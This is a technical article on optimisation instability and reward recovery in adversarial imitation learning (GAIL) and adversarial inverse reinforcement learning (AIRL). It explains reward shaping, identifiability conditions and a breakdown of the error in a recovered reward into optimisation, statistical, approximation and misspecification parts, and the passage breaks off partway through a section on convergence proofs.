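# Optimization instability in adversarial imitation and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

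## How adversarial imitation and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning work

Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to behave like an expert, using recordings of the expert at work. A second model, a classifier, learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to act so that the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains the agent and classifier in the same way, but also extracts a reward function from the classifier, which is a numerical account of what the expert was trying to achieve. These methods are most appealing for tasks such as walking or driving, which people perform easily but cannot easily write down as a formula. Training can be unstable because the best solution for each model depends on the current state of the other, and both change throughout training.

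### Policies, rewards and the maximum-entropy expert

The setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s'. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r assigns a number to each step. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns a high total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and γ is the discount factor.

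The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π)

A policy's expected total reward is then the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) restates the known result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert.

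Expert demonstrations are recorded states and actions of the agent to imitate. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use them, fits a policy to the recorded pairs by supervised learning. However, a small mistake can take the learner to a state the recordings barely cover, where another mistake is more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that explains the recorded behaviour. A reward function can also be more useful than a policy, because it may remain valid in a new environment where the old actions fail.

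Many rewards explain the same behaviour, however. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. The usual way forward is a specific model of how the expert chooses, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full. The maximum-entropy expert model assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions. Its policy is

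π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Q is the soft value of an action and V the soft value of a state. The difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the soft advantage, so the model can be written as π_E = exp A. If one action has a soft value one unit above another's, the expert takes it e ≈ 2.7 times as often. The model treats mistakes as random events that are less likely the more soft value they lose. It gives every finite set of demonstrations a nonzero probability, which matters when the experts are human. The scale of the reward now matters, since scaling up the same reward describes a less random expert.

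In a small environment with known dynamics, fitting this model is straightforward. Each iteration computes the optimal policy for the current reward, compares its visits with the expert's, and takes one gradient step that raises the reward for whatever the expert does more often. Computing the optimal policy takes most of the computation, because every small change to the reward requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem. Adversarial methods only partly solve this problem between reward updates.

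### GAIL

Ho and Ermon studied the policy produced by running IRL and then running reinforcement learning on the reward it finds. They proved that the reward and the policy form a saddle point, where neither side can improve its own objective, and that one can search for the policy directly. This policy minimizes a distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus an entropy term. The distance depends on how one regularizes the reward. With no regularization, the policy matches the expert exactly. This is useless with a finite sample, because most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in the demonstrations, and an exact match would prevent the learner from visiting any of them.

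Their regularizer turns the distance into the best score that a classifier can reach. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon's own D is the learner's probability; *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it the way round used here.) The objective of generative adversarial imitation learning, GAIL, is

min over π, max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ H(π)

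where H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ ≥ 0 its weight. For a fixed policy the best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), with ρ_E the expert's occupancy measure. If one puts that back into the objective, what remains is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they coincide.

The algorithm alternates between the two sides:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions it visits.
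2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's weights, so that D rises on the demonstrations and falls on the fresh recordings.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward for each recorded step, −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Take one reinforcement-learning step on the policy with that reward, then return to the first step with the new policy.

Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the last step because it limits how far each update can move the policy. Without that limit, a noisy gradient could move the policy far in the wrong direction.

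In step 3, where the expert goes three times as often as the learner, an ideal D is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.39. Where they go equally often, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69, and where the learner goes three times as often, the reward falls to 0.29. The reward is always positive, which is harmless if all episodes last equally long. But Gleave and Toyer warn that implementations often treat the end of an episode as worth exactly zero, in which case an always-positive reward rewards the agent just for staying alive. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce seemingly competent movement.

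The saddle-point proof covers finite state and action spaces and uses occupancy measures, over which the objective is convex. Swapping the order of "min" and "max" also requires an unrestricted class of cost functions, a condition that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states explicitly in its summary of GAIL. The algorithm uses two neural networks and updates them alternately, one step at a time. The proof identifies the solution but does not show that these updates converge to it.

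### Why a converged GAIL discriminator holds no reward

If the loop reaches its optimum with λ = 0, the two occupancy measures are equal, and the best discriminator is ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_E) = 1/2 at every state and action. Its reward is log 2 everywhere. A constant reward favours no action, so a new policy trained on it from scratch would learn nothing about the task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason a GAIL discriminator cannot serve as a reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not class GAIL as fully an IRL method on similar grounds, and *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon aimed to bypass the reward and so never analysed it.

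In practice, a GAIL discriminator is seldom flat. For any current policy, the ideal discriminator yields the reward −log(1 − D) = log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which depends only on the ratio of the expert's visitation frequency, ρ_E, to the learner's, ρ_π. If a learner has mastered walking but still turns badly, the discriminator gives higher rewards for good turns but hardly distinguishes good steps from typical ones. Its shape therefore reflects the learner's current errors. It contains information about the expert's goals only because training has not converged, or because the networks and the sample are imperfect.

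When the entropy weight λ is above zero, the policy at the saddle point is somewhat more random than the expert, so their occupancy measures differ and D is not exactly constant. In principle, D then still provides a reward, but a weak one. The policy is soft-optimal for that reward at temperature λ, so the advantages equal λ log π. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one, where they improved results with λ = 0.001. At that setting, the advantages would differ by a few thousandths, and sampling noise can easily obscure differences that small.

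### AIRL: filling in the policy's own probabilities

The remedy began with an observation about generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators trained against a classifier from which GAIL borrowed its objective. With an ordinary GAN, nobody can compute the probability that the generator produces a given image. A policy, by contrast, states the probability of each of its actions. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, therefore proposed to hand that known quantity to the discriminator and let it learn only the other half of the ratio. For a whole trajectory τ with known probability q(τ) under the learner, their discriminator is

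D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

where c is a learned cost and Z a normalizing constant. Here p is just the maximum-entropy model of the expert. Finn and colleagues showed that training this discriminator optimizes the same objective as maximum-entropy IRL. They also noted that the best p is the expert's own distribution regardless of what the learner does, and suggested that this independence "may significantly improve the stability of training".

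Fu and colleagues found that judging whole trajectories gave estimates with too much variance, and moved to single state-action pairs. Their adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, AIRL, uses the discriminator

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

where f is a learned function and π(a|s) comes straight from the current policy. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since 1 − D = π / (exp f + π), the two logarithms share a denominator, which cancels:

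log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

(Fu and colleagues print the opposite sign once, in their background section, but their algorithm and proofs use the sign given above.) Summed over an episode, the term −log π is an entropy bonus, so the policy is solving the same problem as the maximum-entropy expert, with f in place of the reward. The training loop is the same as GAIL's except for the form of D and the reward in step 3.

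At the solution, the policy equals the expert's and D is 1/2 everywhere, just as in GAIL. But D now contains π explicitly, so it equals 1/2 only when exp f = π. Hence f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s), which is the soft advantage A(s, a) under the maximum-entropy model. If the expert takes one action with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, f is −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second, even though D is 1/2 for both.

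The independence that Finn and colleagues hoped for does not fully survive the move to single pairs. A discriminator that sees state-action pairs also picks up how often each side visits the state, and the formula for D corrects only for the action. Write d_E(s) and d_π(s) for the shares of expert and learner samples that fall in state s. Against a fixed learner, the ideal function is

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s))

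The second term is zero only in states that the learner and the expert visit equally often. In a state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert, f is too low by log 2, about 0.69, for every action. AIRL's f therefore reflects the learner's incomplete training as well as the expert's behavior.

Gleave and Toyer prove a partial result about AIRL's behaviour during training. If f is already the soft advantage of some reward, and the policy is optimal for that reward, the discriminator's gradient is half that of maximum-entropy IRL. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics and no discounting, although people routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems. Also, f is not guaranteed to be an advantage function at any point in training. They offer the result as intuition for why AIRL often works and do not claim that it proves convergence. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*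 (2020) describes AIRL's overall objective as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner's visitation distribution to the expert's, whereas GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### Reward shaping, and when AIRL recovers the true reward

An advantage function is a legitimate reward, in the sense that optimizing it reproduces the expert. It is a poor one to take elsewhere. The reason is reward shaping, the addition of a potential difference to a reward:

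r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

for any function Φ of the state. Along an infinite discounted trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no action can change. The optimal policy is therefore the same, and so, as Gleave and Toyer prove, is the soft-optimal one. The advantage is the true reward shaped in just this way, with V as the potential.

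Fu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a three-state example. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning from A gives a reward of +1, and returning from B gives −1. Shaping can move these rewards to the outbound actions, so that a gives +1 and b gives −1. An agent trained on either reward chooses a. If the destinations are then swapped, the true reward favors b, but an agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a and receives a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

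Demonstrations from one environment cannot tell these two rewards apart. AIRL's answer is to restrict the form of f:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s)

Here g is meant to hold the reward and h to soak up the shaping. The theorem in Fu and colleagues' paper states that, under certain conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the expert's soft value function plus a constant. The argument is short. In a deterministic environment with a reward that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Set this equal to f, and collect everything about the current state on one side:

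[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ [V(s') − h(s')]

The left side does not depend on the action, so V − h must have the same value at every state reachable from s in one step. If chains of shared predecessors connect all the states, V − h is constant everywhere, and so is g − r.

The first condition is that the true reward depends only on the state. If it also depends on actions, g(s) cannot represent it, and a g that takes actions as input can absorb shaping again.

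The method also assumes deterministic dynamics. Gleave and Toyer point out that in a random environment, two actions may lead to the same next state but have different advantages, in which case no function of s and s' equals the advantage. The trajectory-level model behind the method also wrongly assumes that the expert can control random outcomes. Suppose a shortcut ends half the time at a goal worth 1 and half the time at a penalty of −100. The model treats the expert as able to choose the goal, with only log 2 subtracted from the reward. With enough discounting, it therefore predicts that an expert will prefer the shortcut to a slower, perfectly safe path.

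Fu and colleagues call the condition on chains decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, and the condition holds if chains of these links connect every pair of states. Gleave and Toyer's counterexample is a grid on which every move goes to an adjacent square. If the squares are coloured like a checkerboard, every move changes colour, so no link joins a white square to a black one. AIRL may then return a reward that is too low by 1 on every white square and too high by γ on every black one. These errors don't change which policy is best in the original grid, because every path alternates between the colours. In a new grid where the agent can stand still, they give it an incentive to stay on a black square.

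Researchers disagree about how often real tasks meet the decomposability condition. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments meet it, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated-robot and Atari benchmarks do. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims that some environments satisfy decomposability and still leave the potential free to vary. A companion analysis, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls the condition overly restrictive and hard to verify. Both papers instead require P − I to have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states and I is the identity matrix. This requirement looks easier to meet and may be too weak. Two states that lead only to each other satisfy it, but if each offers only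 one action, every reward fits the behaviour there, so the rank requirement needs a further assumption to identify the reward.

Adding environments can repair a failed condition, but collecting more data from the same environment does not. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a reward to transfer to any dynamics, which requires at least two experts who share a reward and act under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the corresponding guarantee covers only local changes in the dynamics.

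The last condition is easy to overlook: the theorem describes the global optimum of the training game. Away from it, the mismatch in state visits enters the result directly. The term log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)) depends on the state alone, and so does g. Where the other conditions hold, the ideal discriminator against an unfinished learner therefore has

g(s) = r(s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)) + constant

All of the error ends up in the function that the user takes as the recovered reward, and none in the shaping function h.

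### What practitioners call instability

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) observe in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that many recent methods are variants of GAIL built to overcome its "known challenges". Many of these challenges are loosely called "instability", a term that covers several distinct problems.

One form of instability is oscillation, in which the policy's return (its total score under the true reward) rises and then falls, sometimes repeatedly, so the quality of the final policy depends on when training stopped. Another is variation across seeds, in which the same code and demonstrations produce very different scores when only the random initialization changes. Collapse can mean two things. The policy may lose its competence altogether, for instance after the discriminator becomes so accurate that D is near zero on everything the learner does and the GAIL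 reward is flat at its minimum. Or it may settle on one of several behaviours in the demonstrations and drop the rest, which is called mode collapse. Results can also depend on settings such as the learning rates, the entropy weight or the number of discriminator steps per policy step. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search.

Most of these complaints concern the policy, because people plot its score, but AIRL's reward can also fail. Fu and colleagues report that a reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, because the discriminator trains on the current learner's behaviour and isn't trained to keep penalizing mistakes that the learner no longer makes. A new policy trained from scratch on the final reward will make those mistakes. Their partial fix was to mix in samples from the previous 20 iterations when training the discriminator. This creates another problem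 if D still contains only the current policy's probabilities, as in the formula, because f then equals log π_E only once the policy has matched the expert for all 20 iterations in the mixture, which may never happen in an oscillating run.

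## Four sources of error in a recovered reward

A reward that loses its earlier signal is wrong because training failed, but a recovered reward can also be wrong after flawless training. The demonstrations may be too few, the reward function may have too simple a form, or the expert may not choose actions in the way the method assumes. Attributing a bad reward to the optimizer requires ruling out these other causes first. One way to do this is to compare the recovered reward with a series of ideal rewards, each free of one more source of error than the last.

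### From the recovered reward to the true one

Suppose that a run of AIRL returns the reward r̂. Four other rewards matter:

- r₁ is the exact solution for the same demonstrations, the same objective and the same reward class, meaning the set of reward functions that the chosen network or formula can express.
- r₂ is the exact solution for the same objective and class, but with unlimited demonstrations.
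- r₃ is the exact solution with unlimited demonstrations and no restriction on the reward class.
- r* is the true reward, on which the expert acts.

The distance from r̂ to r₁ is the optimization error, since a perfect optimizer would have returned r₁. The distance from r₁ to r₂ is the statistical error, and the distance from r₂ to r₃ is the approximation error. The distance from r₃ to r* is the misspecification error, since with unlimited data and an unrestricted class, only the assumed model of the expert can still be wrong.

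If d is a reward distance, a number that expresses how much two rewards differ, the triangle inequality gives

d(r̂, r*) ≤ d(r̂, r₁) + d(r₁, r₂) + d(r₂, r₃) + d(r₃, r*)

The sum of the four errors is only an upper bound on the total error, because errors in different directions can partly cancel. Someone who walks three kilometres east and then two west ends up only one kilometre from home. A large optimization error therefore guarantees a bad reward only if it exceeds the sum of the other three errors.

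### One state and two actions

An expert chooses between two actions in a single state, and both actions lead back to that state. Action 2 has reward 0, and the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7. (The numbers in this example are the author's own arithmetic.) Under the maximum-entropy expert model, the odds of action 1 against action 2 are e^r to 1, where r is the reward of action 1. Odds of 7 to 3 therefore give r = ln(7/3) = 0.847. The distance between two rewards here is the difference between their values of r.

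Twenty demonstrations contain 14 choices of action 1 on average, but about 23% of samples contain 12 or fewer. With 12, the exact solution is ln(12/8) = 0.405, a statistical error of 0.442. The typical statistical error is about 0.49 with 20 demonstrations, and reducing it to 0.1 takes roughly 480.

With unlimited data but a reward class capped at 0.5, the approximation error is 0.347. If the expert is only half as sensitive to reward as the model assumes, the odds are e^(r/2) to 1 and the true reward is 1.695. The misspecification error is 0.847, and more recordings of the same choices would not reveal it. Finally, if the data, the class and the model introduce no error but training stops at 1.2, the optimization error is 0.353.

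The choice of expert model can matter even more. A common alternative assumes that the expert takes only optimal actions. Such an expert would take both actions only if they were equally good, so the same behaviour implies a reward of 0.

In practice the errors come together. Keep the cap, the 12 choices in 20 and the half-sensitive expert, and let training stop at 0.3:

| Reward | Value for action 1 | Distance to the next row |
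|---|---|---|
| Returned by training | 0.300 | 0.105 (optimization) |
| Exact, 20 demonstrations, capped class | 0.405 | 0.095 (statistical) |
| Exact, unlimited data, capped class | 0.500 | 0.347 (approximation) |
| Exact, unlimited data, no cap | 0.847 | 0.847 (misspecification) |
| True reward | 1.695 | |

Every step goes upwards, so the four errors add up exactly to the total of 1.395. But the statistical error has fallen from 0.442 to 0.095, because the cap blocks most of the correction that more data would bring. Lifting the cap before adding data has no effect, since 0.405 is below the cap. The approximation error is then zero and the statistical error is again 0.442. The two sum to 0.442 in either order, but the share of a reward's error that counts as statistical depends partly on the order of the comparisons. Optimization error is less ambiguous, because the actual run fixes both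 the data and the class.

Errors can also cancel. With the correct expert model, no cap, and 12 choices in 20, an exact solver returns 0.405. A poor solver that overshoots by 0.442 returns the true reward, 0.847, although the sizes of the two errors sum to 0.884. For the same reason, better optimization can make the recovered reward less accurate. With the half-sensitive expert and unlimited data, a run that stops at 1.2 is 0.495 from the true reward, but a properly trained run settles at 0.847, where the error is also 0.847.

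If the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.95, more than a third of samples of 20 actions contain no other action. The exact maximum-entropy reward for such a sample is infinite, while the true reward is ln 19 = 2.94. Any run that stops at a finite value therefore has an infinite optimization error, but its reward is closer to the true one than the exact solution is.

### When each solution is a set

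In the example, the convention that action 2 has reward 0 makes each solution a single number. Without it, rewards of 5.847 and 5 describe the same expert as 0.847 and 0. In longer tasks, reward shaping gives more rewards that fit the same expert, and even more fit if one assumes only that the expert is optimal. For that last case, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) argue in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that a method should recover every reward that fits, because finding a single one is trivial. Each ideal solution is therefore a set of rewards, and training returns one member of one such set.

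This non-identifiability is a separate source of error, because it remains when the other four errors are zero. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives the example of someone who drives very fast, either because they like it or because they are late. Both rewards explain the driving, so we can't choose between them from the recording, but they lead to different predictions for a day when the driver is not late.

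The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from any member of either set to the closest member of the other. It satisfies the triangle inequality, which the distance between the two closest members does not. For example, if a wide set touches a second set at one end and a third at the other, its closest members are at distance zero from both, even though the second and third sets are far apart.

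Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar two-way test and compare its halves to recall and precision. Every possible true reward must have a good counterpart in the recovered set, and every recovered reward must be a good counterpart of some possible true reward. A counterpart is good if the policy that is optimal for it loses little value under the true reward. Zhao and colleagues object that this test takes too little account of errors in the estimated dynamics, and they describe problems where it indicates perfect recovery even though the reward sets are far apart. Their own measure pairs rewards that have the same value function and advantages, and takes the largest distance within any pair. It is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance built on the same underlying distance between rewards. They also note that the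 field has no agreed measure.

Optimization error is the distance from r̂ to the nearest member of the exact solution set. A run that returns 5.847 and 5 has no optimization error. An AIRL run that returns the checkerboard reward from Gleave and Toyer's grid also has none, because that reward solves the training problem exactly.

### What the existing error bounds cover

Most of the theory concerns statistical error. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, analysed how limited knowledge of the expert's policy and of the environment affects the reward. Lindner and colleagues extended their result to tasks with a fixed number of steps H. For every reward r that explains the true expert in the true environment, some reward r' explains the estimated expert in the estimated environment and satisfies

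|r_h(s, a) − r'_h(s, a)| ≤ A_h(s, a) · |π_E(a|s) − π̂_E(a|s)| + Σ_s' V_{h+1}(s') · |P(s'|s, a) − P̂(s'|s, a)|

Here h is the current step, P is the probability of the next state, and hats mark estimates. A is the value lost by taking an action that the expert avoids, and V is the value of a state. Both are at most H − h times the largest possible reward. With ten steps left, an error of 0.1 in the estimated probability of an action can therefore shift the reward by up to its entire range. If the learner can query any state and action, the number of queries that uniform sampling needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε takes four times as many queries.

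The theorem does not account for misspecification, approximation or optimization error, because it assumes an optimal expert and an unrestricted table of rewards and describes the feasible set without addressing whether a solver can find it. It guarantees only that the recovered set contains a good reward, and an algorithm may pick a different one.

Later work on feasible sets has the same gaps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) considers worse demonstrators alongside an optimal one and splits the error into three components, all of them estimation errors. The component due to the optimal expert's policy disappears once the learner knows one action that the expert takes in each state. The maximum-entropy model requires much more data, because its reward depends on how often the expert takes each action. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse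 RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, reported that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set scaled to large state spaces, where GAIL and AIRL are usually applied.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound a different quantity, the value that a policy loses if someone learns and optimizes the reward with a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's own γ₀:

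value lost ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π| / δ) / 2N) + (γ₀ − γ̂) · R_max / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, |S| the number of states and R_max the largest possible reward. |Π| counts the policies that some reward makes optimal at γ̂, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is statistical error, which falls with more data and rises with γ̂, because a longer horizon allows more policies and so more ways to overfit. The second term is the error from planning with the wrong discount factor, a misspecification that the user chooses deliberately. Xu and colleagues call it "policy optimization error", although their analysis has no term for a solver that fails or for a reward class that is too small.

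They tested the idea on four grid tasks with γ₀ = 0.99, using linear-programming and maximum-entropy versions of IRL. For each discount factor, they counted the states where the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data, so deliberately using the wrong discount factor reduced the total error. The bound explains the direction of this effect better than its size. At γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 R_max, while no policy can earn more than 100 R_max.

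Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic about the effect of a wrong discount factor, largely because they measure error in the reward instead of in the policy's actions. In their framework, the expert turns a reward into behaviour according to one model, while the learner assumes another. The learner then returns a reward for which the assumed model predicts the observed behaviour exactly. The assumed model is ε-robust if, among other conditions, the returned reward always lies within ε of the true one.

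Their distance first removes shaping and other changes that can't alter the ranking of policies, then rescales what is left to a standard length. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if one is the reverse of the other. By this measure the half-sensitive expert adds no error, since a wrong sensitivity only rescales the reward. Every error in the one-state example disappears too, because 0.405, 0.5, 0.847, 1.2 and 1.695 all rank action 1 first. The measure is adequate if the reward only has to identify the best action, but it is too lenient if the reward will be used to predict how often the expert takes that action or will be added to a separate penalty, because both uses depend on its scale.

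Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is wrong, however slightly, no guarantee below a distance of 0.5 is possible. They prove the same for wrong dynamics. With the expert's γ, adding a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward doesn't change the expert's behavior, and neither does subtracting it, so the learner gives one answer for both resulting rewards. Under a different γ, the shaping no longer cancels, leaving the difference between the discount factors times the potential Φ(s'). With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 100, that is a reward of 1 for entering a state. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the original reward, and it has opposite signs in the two cases. The two rewards are then almost 1 apart, so any single answer must be about 0.5 or more from one of them.

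Another of their theorems, which also bears on statistical error, shows that for any continuous model of the expert, including maximum entropy, two policies can be arbitrarily similar while their rewards are almost the maximum distance apart. In the one-state example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 give action 1 probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975. It would take many samples to tell these experts apart, yet their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1.

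These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and it isn't clear how often real tasks come near them. Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted reward class might rule some of them out, as long as it still contains the true reward. Their framework leaves out the other three errors because it assumes that the learner observes the expert's policy without sampling noise, fits it exactly, and has a reward class that contains the true reward.

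For a bound with an explicit optimization term, one has to look at a neighbouring problem. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value function of one policy from data that another policy collected. Huang and Jiang (2022), in *Beyond the Return*, do this with a game much like adversarial imitation, in which a value function q minimizes an objective and a discriminator maximizes it. If q̂ is the function that training returns, then with high probability

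‖q̂ − q_true‖ ≤ √((4ε_stat + 2ε_approx + 2ε_opt) / M)

The optimization term ε_opt is the sum of two gaps. One is how much the discriminator could still gain against q̂. The other is how much worse q̂ performs than the best available q when each is paired with its strongest discriminator. M measures how sharply the objective curves around its minimum. The bound has no misspecification term because the data include the rewards, so nobody has to infer them from an expert's behaviour.

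The theorem does not apply directly to AIRL. It requires M to be positive, which Huang and Jiang ensure by adding a strongly convex regularizer, but M is not guaranteed to be positive when the reward comes from a neural network. In their experiment on a 10 × 10 grid without the regularizer, the estimated value function was generally poor, but the estimate of the policy's total return remained accurate. AIRL could likewise produce a policy that scores well even though the reward it recovers is bad.

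### How to measure each error separately

With a simulated expert in a small environment, one can compute every reward in the chain:

1. For optimization error, solve for r₁ directly and compare it with what adversarial training returned on the same demonstrations, with the same reward class.
2. For statistical error, run the exact solver on many fresh sets of demonstrations and on one very large set. Adversarial training is unsuitable here, because more data may also change how well it converges.
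3. For approximation error, keep the very large set, or use the expert's exact occupancy measure, and enlarge the reward class until the exact solution stops changing.
4. For misspecification error, generate demonstrations from experts of known type. One should follow the assumed model exactly, and others should depart from it in a known way, such as half the sensitivity or a different discount factor.

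A single experiment can isolate optimization error from the other sources. The experimenter simulates a maximum-entropy expert, gives the algorithm the expert's exact occupancy measure, and represents the reward as an unrestricted table. Any remaining difference between r̂ and the nearest exact solution is optimization error.

Huang and Jiang did something close to the first step, but their purpose was to study statistical error without "difficult minimax optimization". They restricted both the value function and the discriminator to linear functions, which turned the game into a convex problem that standard software can solve. To measure optimization error, one would solve the same problem both ways and compare the answers.

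The exact solver must optimize the same objective as AIRL. AIRL and maximum-entropy IRL share a solution when the reward class is unrestricted, but with a restricted class they may trade off the unavoidable errors differently and recover different rewards. Part of the difference between those rewards would then come from the objectives rather than from failed training. A fair comparison requires either solving AIRL's game exactly or using a reward class large enough for the two solutions to coincide.

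Simulated robots are harder, because no exact solver exists for them. The best solution from many long runs can stand in for r₁, but it has an unknown error. With human experts, misspecification is the main obstacle, since nobody has the experts' true reward to compare with. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring the simplest combination of a reward function and a model of the expert is not enough to learn both from a single data set.

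### Why losses and seeds are poor substitutes

Neither the training loss nor agreement between seeds is a reliable guide to the error in the reward, though both are easier ways to judge convergence than computing an exact solution.

The loss can be nearly flat around its minimum, so a small optimization gap can leave a large error in the recovered reward. In Huang and Jiang's bound, the error depends on the square root of the ratio of the gap to M. With no other errors, a gap of 0.01 allows a function error of 0.14 if M is 1, and of 1.4 if M is 0.01. In the one-state example, maximum-entropy IRL minimizes the average negative log-probability of the expert's choices. Raising the reward 42% above the exact solution, from 0.847 to 1.2, increases this loss by only 2%, from 0.611 to 0.623.

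Experts who rarely vary their behaviour make this worse. If the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.999, the reward is ln 999 = 6.91. A reward of 4.60 gives a probability of 0.99, and its loss is only 0.007 above the minimum. This gap is about half the one in the previous case, although the reward error is more than six times as large. States that the expert seldom visits add a further problem, because the loss weights errors in each state by how often the expert visits it.

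A similar error can occur in adversarial training. Suppose the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.7, the learner takes it with probability 0.6, and a poorly trained discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything. The objective is then −1.386, the same as at the saddle point. By AIRL's formula, D = 1/2 means that exp f = π, so f reflects the learner's policy instead of the expert's and gives action 1 a reward 0.405 higher than action 2. The best discriminator would increase this gap to 0.847 but raise the objective only to −1.375.

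Runs with different seeds can also agree on a wrong value. Suppose ten runs end between 1.19 and 1.21 when the exact solution is 0.847. The spread is only 0.02, but every run has an optimization error of about 0.35. Adding more seeds would make the estimate more precise without reducing that error. This can easily happen if all the runs share a learning rate that is too low or a training budget that is too short. It can also happen if every learner gets stuck in the same place, because the mismatch in state visits then distorts every run's reward in the same way.

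A wide spread also doesn't prove that optimization failed, since two seeds may return different members of the same exact solution set. Seeds usually share one set of demonstrations, so they also share its statistical error. With 12 choices in 20, every seed that converges returns 0.405. Drawing new demonstrations for each seed would include the statistical error in the spread, but detecting an optimization error common to all the runs would still require an exact solution for comparison.

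## Convergence proofs for the training game

Measuring a training run's optimization error requires an exact solution for comparison, whereas a convergence theorem provides a guarantee in advance. Researchers have proved several such theorems for adversarial imitation since 2019. Most bound how well an average of the learner's policies imitates the expert, and only two give any guarantee about the reward.

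### Where the convexity is lost

Most of these proofs replace GAIL's classifier with a reward function r from some class of functions. The game is then

min over π, max over r: J(π_E; r) − J(π; r) − λψ(r)

where J(π; r) is the expected total reward of policy π, ψ is a regularizer that penalizes some rewards more than others, and λ is its weight. The reward player picks the reward on which the expert outscores the learner by the widest margin, and the policy player tries to close that margin. The widest margin over the whole class, leaving out the regularizer, is the imitation gap.

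In terms of occupancy measures, J(π_E; r) − J(π; r) is the sum of (ρ_E − ρ_π) · r over all state-action pairs, which is linear in each of ρ_π and r. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy, so the policy player chooses from a convex set. If the reward class is closed, bounded and convex, and ψ is convex, the game is convex-concave and has a saddle point.

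The algorithms, however, adjust the parameters of a policy. Suppose an agent must choose correctly in two states to earn a reward of 1. The right action in the first state leads to the second, and the wrong one ends the episode. If the agent chooses correctly with probability p in the first state and q in the second, its expected return is p · q.

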